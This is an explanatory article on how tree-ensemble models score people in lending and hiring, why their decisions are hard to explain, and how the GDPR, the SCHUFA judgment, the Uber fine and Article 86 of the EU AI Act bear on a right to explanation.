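# The right to explanation and decisions made by tree ensembles

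## How tree ensembles score people and why their decisions are hard to explain

The right to explanation is a person's legal right to be given reasons for a decision that a computer system made, or helped to make, about them. It comes up wherever organisations score large numbers of people, as banks do with loan applicants, hospitals with patients and employers with job candidates. Much of this scoring uses tree ensembles, models that combine the outputs of many decision trees. The two common kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. European and American law now requires many users of these scores to give reasons for them, but nobody can trace by eye how several hundred trees produce one score.

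A tree ensemble takes in one row of a table, with each row describing one person. Each column holds a feature, which is one piece of information about the person, such as income. The ensemble outputs a score, which the organisation compares with a cut-off, the value at which its decision changes.

### From one tree to many

A decision tree is a branching chart of yes-or-no questions about the features. Each answer leads either to a further question or to an end point, known as a leaf, and every leaf carries a number. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, the paper that introduced gradient boosting, writes a tree with J leaves as a sum:

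h(x) = b₁·1(x ∈ R₁) + b₂·1(x ∈ R₂) + … + b_J·1(x ∈ R_J)

Here x is the person's row of features, R₁ is the set of all possible rows that lead to leaf 1, and b₁ is the number on that leaf. The symbol 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each row leads to only one leaf, so the terms for the other leaves are 0 and the tree outputs that leaf's b.

A training program builds the tree from past cases with known outcomes. Trying every possible tree would take far too long, so the program usually builds the tree one split at a time. It sorts the cases by a feature, scans for the threshold that gives the best split, divides the cases there, and repeats the search within each part. *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, part of the manual for the popular boosting library XGBoost, describes this method.

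Small trees are easy to read. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave trees an A+ for interpretability. He recalled showing a large tree about delays in criminal trials to a meeting of Colorado judges, one of whom saw at once which district was slow. But he gave trees only a B for prediction, and they are also unstable. In his experiments, removing a random 2–3% of the training cases could produce quite a different tree with almost the same error.

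A random forest, as described in *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001), makes use of that instability. The program draws a new training set from the old one at random with replacement, so some cases appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. It grows a tree on this sample, but at each split it may choose only among a few randomly picked features. It does this a hundred times or more. The trees then vote on the outcome or, if the output is a number, the forest averages their predictions.

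Averaging helps only if the trees make different mistakes. Breiman proved that a forest's error rate is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s measures how decisively the trees favour the right answer on average and ρ measures how far their successes and failures coincide. The bound is loose, but it shows why forests use random samples and random features, which both lower ρ. On a German data set of 1,000 credit applicants, the forest misclassified 24.4% of cases and its individual trees 33.3%. This gap somewhat overstates the forest's advantage over an ordinary tree, because the forest's own trees are deliberately randomised. On a set of diabetes records, such trees had an error rate of 33.1% and the forest 24.2%, but an ordinary single tree, which Breiman tested in the *Two Cultures* essay, had an error rate of 25.3%.

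Gradient boosting adds trees in turn, and each new tree corrects the sum so far. Suppose that 80% of past borrowers repaid. The model starts by predicting 0.8 for everyone, which leaves an error of +0.2 for each borrower who repaid and −0.8 for each who defaulted. The program fits a small tree to these errors. If the tree separates out borrowers with heavily used credit cards, of whom only 60% repaid, the average error in that leaf is −0.2. The program does not apply the whole correction. It multiplies it by a learning rate, say 0.1, so the prediction for this group moves from 0.8 to 0.78. Then it recomputes the errors and fits the next tree to them. After M trees the score is

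F(x) = F₀ + ν·h₁(x) + ν·h₂(x) + … + ν·h_M(x)

where F₀ is the starting value, ν the learning rate and h₁ to h_M the trees. The example uses squared error as the measure of fit. For yes-or-no outcomes the program normally uses a different measure and fits each tree to the direction in which the score should move to reduce it (the gradient, hence the name). The score is then on the scale of log-odds, and a standard formula turns it into a probability.

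Smaller steps, set by a lower learning rate, make a boosted model more accurate but require more trees. In one of Friedman's simulations, a learning rate of 1 did best after 15 trees, with an error 0.48 times that of the best constant prediction. A rate of 0.125 reduced the error to 0.32 times that of the constant prediction but required 146 trees. Friedman notes that the best results can require about 500 trees.

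Random forests and boosted trees are the same kind of model and differ only in how they are trained, as the XGBoost manual points out. Once trained, either one is a list of trees with a rule for adding up their leaves, so anyone who has to explain a result faces a similar task with both.

### Accuracy on tables of personal data

Trees can handle untidy tables about people, in which a few incomes are enormous, some entries are blank, and many columns are irrelevant. A split depends only on the order of the values, so replacing income with its logarithm changes nothing, as Friedman showed, and an extreme income has no more influence than a high one. Irrelevant columns do little harm because the program seldom finds a useful split in them, and trees have their own ways of handling missing values.

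Biecek, Chlebus and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling Machine Learning Algorithms for Credit Scoring*, started with more than five million records and 1,729 variables from the Polish Credit Bureau, and cut the variables to 63 before comparing models. They measured accuracy with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a ranking of borrowers no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. A random forest scored 1.0 on its training data and 0.76 on a test set, but only 0.67 on loans from the following three months. A boosted model's score barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.67, and was about three points higher than that of logistic regression, the traditional method. The forest's drop suggests that a test set from the same period as the training data can overstate how accurately a model will rank a lender's future applicants.

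For years trees also clearly outperformed neural networks on tables, but that lead has now largely gone. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 data sets picked by hand from 1,053. Boosted trees remained strong, but the best neural networks equalled or beat them once the researchers tuned each model and combined several versions of it. Tabular foundation models did best on small data sets. These networks are trained in advance on many tables, then take a new table as context and predict from it without further training.

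*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger but rougher comparison, supports the same conclusion. It ran eight models without tuning on 1,815 data sets small enough for TabPFN, a foundation model. Boosted trees did best on 31.6% of the sets, a conventional neural network on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. Trees did relatively well where features were strongly skewed, as incomes usually are, and they trained much faster than the conventional networks.

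*Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 11 models on 142 data sets, found that foundation models match or beat the alternatives on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Tuned trees and tuned conventional networks lead on larger tables, and also where a model must predict for groups absent from its training data, such as a new hospital. Several of the benchmark's researchers work for a company that builds foundation models, which makes the finding against those models on large tables more credible. A national lender with millions of past loans therefore still has good reason to use trees, while a clinic with 2,000 patient records has less reason than it once had. Tree ensembles remain strong and widely used in health care and finance, according to *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026). Switching to a neural network would not make decisions easier to explain, because people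 cannot follow its inner workings either.

### A loan model with three trees

A boosted model can be small enough to write out in full. For example, a hypothetical lender uses three features: card utilisation (the share of a credit card limit that the applicant has used), missed payments in the past 12 months, and yearly income. Every applicant starts with a score of 0.6. Each of three trees adds to or subtracts from that score, and the lender grants credit if the total is 0 or more.

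| Part of the model | Condition | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | every applicant | +0.6 |
| Tree 1 | card utilisation above 60% | −0.8 |
| | card utilisation 60% or less | +0.4 |
| Tree 2 | missed payment, income under €30,000 | −0.9 |
| | missed payment, income €30,000 or more | −0.3 |
| | no missed payment | +0.5 |
| Tree 3 | income under €30,000 | −0.2 |
| | income €30,000 or more | +0.3 |

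The leaf values already include the learning rate. The lender has also shifted the scale to put the cut-off at zero, so a score of 0 does not mean an even chance of repayment.

The applicant has used 80% of the card limit, has missed one payment in the past 12 months and earns €28,000 a year. Tree 1 gives −0.8, tree 2 gives −0.9 and tree 3 gives −0.2. The score is

0.6 − 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −1.3

and the lender refuses the loan.

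Anyone can check this by hand. Each feature matters only through which side of a single threshold it falls on, so the model distinguishes just 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of applicant, and all eight scores would fit on a card. But income appears in two trees, and in tree 2 it affects the score only for applicants who have missed a payment. The effect of a low income therefore depends on whether the applicant has missed a payment, and boosted models of realistic size contain many such dependencies between features.

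### How readable trees make an unreadable whole

Suppose a model has 500 trees of depth 6, where reaching any leaf takes six questions. A full tree of this depth has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 questions and 2⁶ = 64 leaves, each reached by its own path. Together, 500 such trees have 31,500 questions and 32,000 paths. A person reading one path every ten seconds would need about 89 hours to read them all, and would still not know how they combine.

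Scoring a single applicant uses far less than the whole model, but still too much for a person to follow. It uses one path through each of the 500 trees, with 3,000 questions in total, and the score is the starting value plus 500 mostly small numbers. No single leaf accounts for the refusal. The same feature may appear in hundreds of the paths with a different threshold each time, raising the score in some and lowering it in others.

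The number of different kinds of applicant is also far larger. If the 31,500 thresholds were all different and spread evenly over 20 numerical features, they would cut the range of each feature into 1,576 intervals and divide the possible applicants into about 10⁶⁴ boxes, compared with eight in the three-tree model. Real models repeat many thresholds and so have fewer boxes, but still too many to list on a card.

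The 500 paths can be combined into a single rule, because each path is a list of conditions joined by "and". *LionForests* (Mollas, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2020) starts by taking, for each feature, the range of values that satisfies every path. As long as the person's values stay within those ranges, every tree gives the same output. But many paths bring in many features and leave very narrow ranges. In the paper's illustration, a feature that can run from −1 to 1 is confined between 0.47 and 0.6. For a loan, a rule of this kind might read "income between €27,900 and €28,050, utilisation between 79% and 81%", and so on through 20 features, which would be true but useless to the applicant. The method therefore looks for a smaller set of trees and features that still secures the same majority.

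Explaining an ensemble's decision can be hard for computers as well as people. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines how much computation various explanations require. One task is to check whether some of a person's features are enough to fix the decision, whatever values the others take. For a single tree, a computer can do this in time that grows only moderately with the tree's size. For an ensemble, the problem is coNP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, as is generally assumed, no method can solve every case quickly. Finding the fewest features whose change would reverse the decision is hard in a similar way.

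Bassan and colleagues proved that the problems stay hard even when every tree has a small fixed size. With only a few trees, however, several kinds of explanation become quick to compute. These results concern the worst case, and the final decision rather than the score behind it, so they do not rule out methods that work well on most real models. But they make it unlikely that anyone will find an exact, fast method that works for every ensemble.

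### Kinds of explanation

A request to "explain the model" can mean two things. A global explanation describes the whole model, for instance by showing which features matter most across all applicants or how the average score changes with income. Friedman proposed plotting such averages for boosted trees, but acknowledged that the plots don't describe the model completely. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as an applicant's score of −1.3. Neither kind can replace the other. For example, a bank may truthfully report that missed payments strongly affect scores across its loan book, but it can't give missed payments as the reason for its decision to an applicant who has never missed one.

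An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, so the model can serve as its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method computes after training. It can misdescribe the model even when the model's prediction about the applicant is correct. This risk is clearest with methods designed for any kind of model, which, as Mollas and colleagues note, only approximate what they explain.

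By this definition, the three-tree loan model is interpretable and the 500-tree model is not, although both are tree ensembles. Interpretability here depends more on a model's size than on its type, so a single tree with thousands of leaves would not be interpretable either. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F.

However, a person can follow a calculation and still not know the reasons for the result. The applicant can see that tree 2 took 0.9 off the score because of a missed payment and a low income together, but nothing in the model divides the 0.9 between the two.

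## Where the demand for explanation came from

In April 2016 the European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. By the time it took effect in May 2018, scholars had been arguing for nearly two years over whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Papers on explaining tree ensembles cite the GDPR as a reason for their work. The law encouraged this line of research but did not create it. People who build and check models already had their own reasons to want explanations, and some of the methods are older than the GDPR.

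### The words in dispute

The relevant provisions place duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. They cover decisions that are solely automated, meaning no human has a meaningful part in them, and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

| Provision | What it gives the person | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Notice that the controller makes such decisions, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Yes |
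| Article 15 | The same information on request | Yes |
| Article 22 | A right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, a right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision | Yes |
| Recital 71 | Similar safeguards, plus a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" | No |

A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble to an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the law's articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. The only explicit mention of a right to an explanation was in a recital, so it was not binding.

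Much of this wording resembled provisions in the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which few lawyers noticed and hardly anyone litigated. The GDPR made these provisions matter more because it applies directly in every member state and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### Whether the GDPR contained the right

The dispute began when Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told computer scientists that the law would "effectively create" a right to explanation. They thought it could require "a complete overhaul of standard and widely used algorithmic techniques". They argued that an adequate explanation would at least show how the features relate to the predictions, so that someone could ask which features count most, or whether the model is less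 likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority. They called random forests "a particular challenge" because they average the predictions of many trees, and expected neural networks to be even harder to explain.

Their brief legal argument relied on Recital 71 in the first version and on Articles 13 and 14 in a later one, as Selbst and Powles pointed out in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017). The predicted overhaul has not happened for tree ensembles, which are still widely used in finance and health care a decade later.

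Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that Goodman and Flaxman had conflated different kinds of explanation. An explanation can cover the whole system or one decision, and it can come before or after the decision. The lender with the three-tree model could tell applicants in advance that it scores them on card utilisation, missed payments and income, and that it refuses anyone who scores below 0. It could report that an applicant's score was −1.3, and that a missed payment and a low income together took off 0.9, only after scoring that applicant. Wachter and colleagues held that the GDPR entitled people only to the general description, and called this a "right to be informed".

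They noted that Article 22 lists the minimum safeguards a controller must provide, and that an explanation is not on the list. Recital 71 could help to resolve an ambiguity in that list, but they saw none. They quoted an earlier judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which held that a recital "cannot in itself constitute such a rule".

The omission also looked deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in the article. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, suggested in 2014 putting it in the recital instead, and the final text did so.

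Articles 13 and 14 failed for a different reason. A controller gives the notice they require when it collects the data, or soon afterwards if the data come from a third party. No decision exists yet, so the notice can only describe the system. Article 15 was harder to dismiss, because a person can also use it after a decision. Wachter and colleagues relied on how countries and courts had applied the 1995 directive, and concluded that the right of access covered only how the system works in general. They added that it would be unfair to fine controllers for neglecting a duty that no article clearly stated.

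Still, they did not oppose explanation. They feared the GDPR would prove "toothless" and recommended changes to strengthen it. They also accepted that courts might later count an explanation among the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires.

Selbst and Powles thought the reply did more harm than the original claim. Wachter and colleagues had found a right to a description of how a system works, which is itself a kind of explanation, but their paper's title denied that a right to explanation existed. Selbst and Powles expected the first company sued under these provisions to cite that title in its defence.

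Their own reading started from Articles 13 to 15. The information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is presumably not an expert. Under the functional test they proposed, the information must at least enable the person to use other rights, such as the right to contest the decision or to bring a discrimination claim. They found some support in the French and Dutch texts, which use words that mean "useful" where the English has "meaningful". In their view, Article 22 did not create the right to explanation, but a right to contest a decision made more sense if the person knew something about the decision.

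Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between explaining the system and explaining a decision. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so a complete account of the system also accounts for every decision. In the three-tree model, for example, anyone with the table of leaf values and the applicant's three facts can work out the −1.3. The argument is weaker for a large ensemble, because neither side thought that the GDPR required a complete account, and a partial one can leave the decision unexplained. A list of the 20 features in a 500-tree model would not show a refused applicant which of them mattered, and Selbst and Powles themselves doubted that a bare list explained much. The disagreement was about what counts as "meaningful" information. If information is meaningful only when it helps someone to contest a decision, it has to include something about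 that decision.

Selbst and Powles set aside whether computer scientists could supply such information. They wrote that if a model could not meet the legal requirement, a controller would have to stop using it, break the law or get the law changed.

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé also argued in 2017 that Articles 13 to 15 support a right. They preferred to call it a right to "legibility", meaning that people should be able to both see and understand how an algorithm uses their data.

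Europe's data protection authorities took a similar view. In draft guidelines of 2017, their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, reasoned that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand its basis. It advised companies to find simple ways of telling people the rationale or criteria behind a decision, and did not ask them to explain the mathematics. SCL's *Automated decisions based on profiling*, a commentary for technology lawyers, points out that a company can't state its criteria unless it knows what they are. This makes the advice harder to follow for a lender with a 500-tree model.

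The main dispute in the literature was still whether the right existed, according to Loredan (2026) in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) says only that Article 22 "potentially" contains a narrow right. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the Court of Justice settled the matter in February 2025, when it ruled that Article 15 gives a right to an explanation of the particular decision. Selbst and Powles had relied on Article 15, among others.

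### Whether the right would help

A right to explanation may do little good even if it exists. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, thought the conditions for using any such right were restrictive and unclear. They also doubted that the explanations computer scientists had learned to produce would match what lawyers meant by meaningful information about the logic of processing. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they added that individual rights in privacy law have tended to put an unreasonable burden on the average person.

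The burden falls on the loan applicant, who would have to request the explanation, understand it, find a mistake in it and then pursue the lender. Discrimination is even harder to establish this way, because it usually shows up only when many applicants are compared, and each of them sees one explanation. This is a difficulty for Selbst and Powles, who wanted an explanation to help people judge whether they had a discrimination claim.

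Edwards and Veale pointed to other parts of the GDPR, including the rights to have data erased and to move it elsewhere, privacy by design, certification, and data protection impact assessments, in which a controller studies the risks of a system. Like the right to explanation, erasure and portability depend on individuals who know their rights and act on them, so the proposal only partly meets its own standard. Impact assessments and certification make the organisation do the work, and can be used to examine how a model treats everyone it scores.

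### How papers on tree ensembles use the law

Parmentier and Vidal (2021) write in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* that the Article 29 Working Party's reading of the GDPR "has triggered extensive research" on counterfactual explanations and recourse. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a different decision. In their example, a loan applicant with an annual revenue of $30,000 learns that $40,000 would have been enough.

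At least one line of technical work came directly from participants in the legal dispute. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, joined Chris Russell in writing the 2018 paper that popularised counterfactual explanations. Parmentier and Vidal cite that paper as part of the research the guidelines prompted.

However, the final GDPR cannot have prompted one of the earlier methods that Parmentier and Vidal survey, because Cui and colleagues published it in 2015, the year before the Parliament adopted the law. That method already used mathematical optimisation to search for the best change to a tree ensemble's input, and Parmentier and Vidal present theirs as an improvement on it. They set out to fix two technical faults in existing searches, which can miss the most natural explanation and can give unstable results even for the same person. Fixing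 these faults would help applicants, but Parmentier and Vidal do not derive either aim from a provision of the GDPR.

Mollas and colleagues put other reasons first in presenting LionForests, their method for turning a forest's many paths into a single rule. They begin with trust, observing that tree ensembles suit many medical and banking tasks but that people avoid them because they are opaque. They then list failures of automated systems: claims that Apple's credit card gave women less credit, accusations that IBM's Watson Health suggested unsafe treatments, and an image-recognition model that specially designed patches could fool.

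After all this, Mollas and colleagues mention the law in one sentence. They write that local explanations are a prerequisite "in certain domains" because of the GDPR and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They do not say which article of the GDPR they mean or what it would require of a rule. The American act dates from 1974, so even the legal demand they cite is older than the GDPR.

Some technical writing is less careful about what counts as law. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security* (2022) calls the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI "a legal document", although they are voluntary.

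The introductions to these two papers on tree ensembles suggest that the GDPR strengthened the case for research that would have had a purpose without it. But two papers are a small sample, and introductions are an imperfect guide to motives because researchers write them partly to persuade reviewers that a problem matters.

### Finding errors, checking banks and winning trust

Interest in explaining tree ensembles is as old as the ensembles themselves. Breiman's interpretability grades and Friedman's plots both date from 2001. By 2016 the subject had its own workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Goodman and Flaxman first presented their claim about the GDPR at that workshop, so they could hardly have started the field.

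Engineers want explanations, whether or not anyone has a right to them, because a model can score well for bad reasons. If an explanation shows that a loan model relies heavily on applicants' account numbers, something is probably wrong with the training data, and the lender will want to know before it lends any money.

Banks must also satisfy their supervisors. In 2011 two US banking regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance that told banks to have their models validated by staff independent of the developers. These checks protect the bank and the financial system from faulty models, whereas the older American duty to give refused borrowers reasons protects the borrower. A validator can also use far more detail than an applicant can, so an explanation that satisfies one may be useless to the other.

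Trust is a separate motive for demanding explanations. The Commission's 2019 guidelines made trustworthiness a policy aim for AI in general, beyond the decisions that Article 22 covers. Chung and colleagues report that the guidelines call for organisations to document how a system reaches decisions and to provide an "understandable explanation of the algorithmic decision-making processes".

Some people want explanations to build trust in a model, while others want reasons for its decisions, and these aims can conflict. Mollas and colleagues hope that greater trust will speed the adoption of machine learning, but a refused applicant may be looking for grounds to distrust the score. An explanation that reassures people about a faulty model increases trust but works against that applicant. Experiments are needed to establish whether explanations increase trust at all.

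The growth of explainable AI research does not show which motive mattered most. Chung and colleagues report that the topic went from niche to prominent within a decade, with an exponential rise in papers at 12 leading conferences. The timing fits the GDPR, but deep neural networks spread in the same years, and their opacity would have created a demand for explanations under any law. Chung and colleagues see a clearer legal influence on the market, where they say new laws have led companies to promote "half-baked" explanation products.

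### How well the research serves the law

Explanation methods mostly suit engineers rather than the people who hold the legal rights, which suggests that legal duties did not shape the methods from the start. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report that considers legal requirements alongside users' needs, found that work on explanation had focused mainly on what data scientists need. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) makes the same criticism and reports that tax lawyers found technically generated explanations completely unlike the ones they normally worked with.

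For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars the output of several explanation methods in a credit case and asked for their reasoning. Opinions ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and the researchers could not say that any method complied with the GDPR, which is weaker than finding that every method violates it. The scholars were giving opinions, and the researchers note that some may have lacked technical knowledge about the explanations they were judging.

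A single standard for explanations may not be possible. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) worked out what several areas of law would require, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company managers. Each area called for different properties, and existing methods did not fully meet the requirements of any. They fell short mainly on correctness, meaning whether the explanation matches what the model does, and on stating how confident to be in it.

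Researchers have begun to work from the legal text to the method. For *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), a legal expert sorted the explanation duties in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems. The team then translated these duties into demands on a method's faithfulness, robustness and complexity, marked each demand as mandatory, desirable or unspecified, and ranked methods by how well they met the demands. The result depends on the expert's reading of the act, but critics can at least see how that reading led to each demand.

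In 2026 Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco F. Huber systematically reviewed the academic literature meant to connect law and explainable AI. According to SmarterArticles' account of their findings, most of it fails to do so. A lender that picks an explanation method because its inventors cite the GDPR therefore still has to check the method against the provision that applies to the lender's own decisions.

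## Deciding whether European law requires an explanation

An organisation that scores people in the EU has to check both the GDPR and the AI Act. The GDPR comes first because the right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where no other EU law provides one. The GDPR's duty to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" applies to decisions covered by Article 22, so a controller starts by determining whether there is a decision, whether it is solely automated, whether it has legal or similarly significant effects, and which exception allows it.

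These tests do not depend on the type of model. A 500-tree ensemble, a neural network and a one-line rule refusing everyone with an income under €15,000 all fall under Article 22 if they determine the outcome without a human. Switching to a simpler model may make a lender's explanations easier to write, but it does not remove the duty to give them.

### Whether a score is already a decision

The decision is harder to identify when a credit bureau computes a score and a bank acts on it than when a bank's own software refuses a loan. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the leading case on Article 22, known as SCHUFA after the German credit bureau involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered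 wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which items went into the score or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. If only the bank decides, the bureau owes no information about its logic, and the bank cannot supply that information because it doesn't have it. The Court of Justice closed the gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

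A bureau that uses a tree ensemble to produce scores for a bank may therefore have to comply with Article 22 itself. If so, it must qualify for one of the exceptions and give the applicant information about how it reached the score. Whether it has these duties depends on how its customers use its scores, so it has to find that out. The bank may also have duties if its software uses the score to refuse applicants without human involvement.

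The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly". According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse consumers in almost all cases. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants below a bureau's cut-off is plainly in the same position as those banks. A bank that refuses 55 is harder to classify, especially if the bureau's score is one of 20 features in the bank's own ensemble.

### When human review counts

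A controller can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but that person's involvement must be real. Under the Article 29 Working Party's final guidelines of February 2018, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the score and has no influence on the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Working Party also expected the controller to record, in its data protection impact assessment, how far people are involved and at what stage.

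A loan officer who sees only "−1.3, refuse" on a screen fails this test because the officer has no other data to consider. An officer who reads the whole file but may not overrule the score also fails. If the lender's records show that officers approved none of the last 1,000 applicants who scored below the cut-off, their review is probably a formality, although officers may also have little reason to overrule a good model. Reviewers can hardly judge whether −1.3 is right without knowing what produced it, so an explanation method may be useful to the lender even when no applicant has a right to its output.

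If software refuses the applicant on Monday and an employee reviews the case on Friday after a complaint, Monday's refusal was still solely automated. The review is one of the safeguards that Article 22 requires for such decisions.

SCHUFA may have made it harder to avoid Article 22 in this way. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, reads the judgment as covering any fully automated part of a process that plays a determining role in the outcome. On that reading, Article 22 covers some decisions in which a human takes the final step. However, the case involved two organisations, and it is less clear that the reasoning extends to a bank whose officers use the bank's own model. If an officer always follows the score, the guidelines bring the decision under Article 22 anyway. It is uncertain whether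 Article 22 applies when officers usually, but not always, follow the score.

### Serious effects and permitted decisions

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for instance by ending a contract or denying a welfare benefit. "Similarly significant" effects are less clearly defined. According to the guidelines, a decision can have such effects if it could seriously affect a person's circumstances or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so applicants refused in this way have an easier argument than most. It is less clear whether being charged a slightly higher interest rate would qualify.

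If a decision meets all three tests, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies. Which exception applies also determines the safeguards the controller must provide.

| Exception | Condition | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person | At least human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a way to contest the decision |
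| Law | EU or national law authorises the decision | Those laid down in the authorising law |
| Consent | The person explicitly consents | The same as for contracts |

Lenders will usually look first to the contract exception, which requires the automated decision to be "necessary". Under the guidelines, it is not necessary if the controller could reach the same goal effectively by a less intrusive method. An online lender with 50,000 applications a month can argue that it could not process them by hand, but a credit union with 40 would struggle to make that case. Consent is no easier to rely on, because people must be able to refuse it freely, and an applicant who can get a loan only through the software has little choice.

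A bureau also has the difficulty that it normally has no contract with the person it scores. It could argue that the person's contract with the bank is enough, or rely on national law. SCHUFA's position depended on a German statute about scoring, and the Court of Justice sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether that statute provided a valid exemption, as the law firm Michalsons notes.

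A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards.

If no exception applies, the decision is unlawful, and a good explanation does not make it lawful.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group, La Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

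The decision covers events from 2018 to 2022. Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. As Toby Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the software suspended drivers it had flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. The authority also found that drivers with low ratings lost their accounts temporarily and sometimes permanently.

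The authority concluded that these decisions were solely automated because no human took part in them, and that they affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account could not earn. So even a temporary suspension can be serious enough for Article 22. The authority also found a separate breach in the information that Uber gave drivers. According to a spokesman in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations* (Newman, 2026), drivers learned too little about the reasons to understand the decisions properly or challenge them. This standard is close to the functional test that Selbst and Powles had proposed.

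Uber said it would appeal. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber told another outlet it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently by software alone. That is hard to reconcile with its claim to Reuters that it never did so, although the wording may be the reporter's.

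Uber also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes the fraud suspensions and all other years, and the authority has published no total. Sterling points out that courts often reduce or overturn large fines on technology companies after years of appeals, so the fine may not stand. The decision also gives little guidance on how much human review would have been enough, because the authority found none at all.

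### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

A lender whose officers genuinely decide each case falls outside Article 22, and Article 86 of the AI Act matters most in such cases. The Commission's original proposal for the act contained no right to explanation. According to AlgoSoc, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to protect people well enough, and the right entered the text later with little discussion.

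The European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the wording. The right belongs to a person affected by a decision that meets these conditions:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the act. Systems for critical infrastructure, in point 2 of that annex, do not count.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similarly significant degree.
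- The person considers that it has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition depends partly on the person's own view. Someone who receives a loan on good terms is unlikely to meet it, but Article 22 also covers favourable decisions.

Annex III covers recruitment systems and systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* notes that the credit entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. If a lender rejects an applicant because a fraud model flagged the application, the applicant may therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Article 22 can still apply, as it did to Uber's fraud suspensions.

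A provider may classify a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task. AlgoSoc fears that organisations will use this option to avoid their duties. The danger is smaller for credit scores, because under Article 6(3) of the act a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and predicting whether someone will repay is profiling. The Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, so adding a loan officer would not change the classification.

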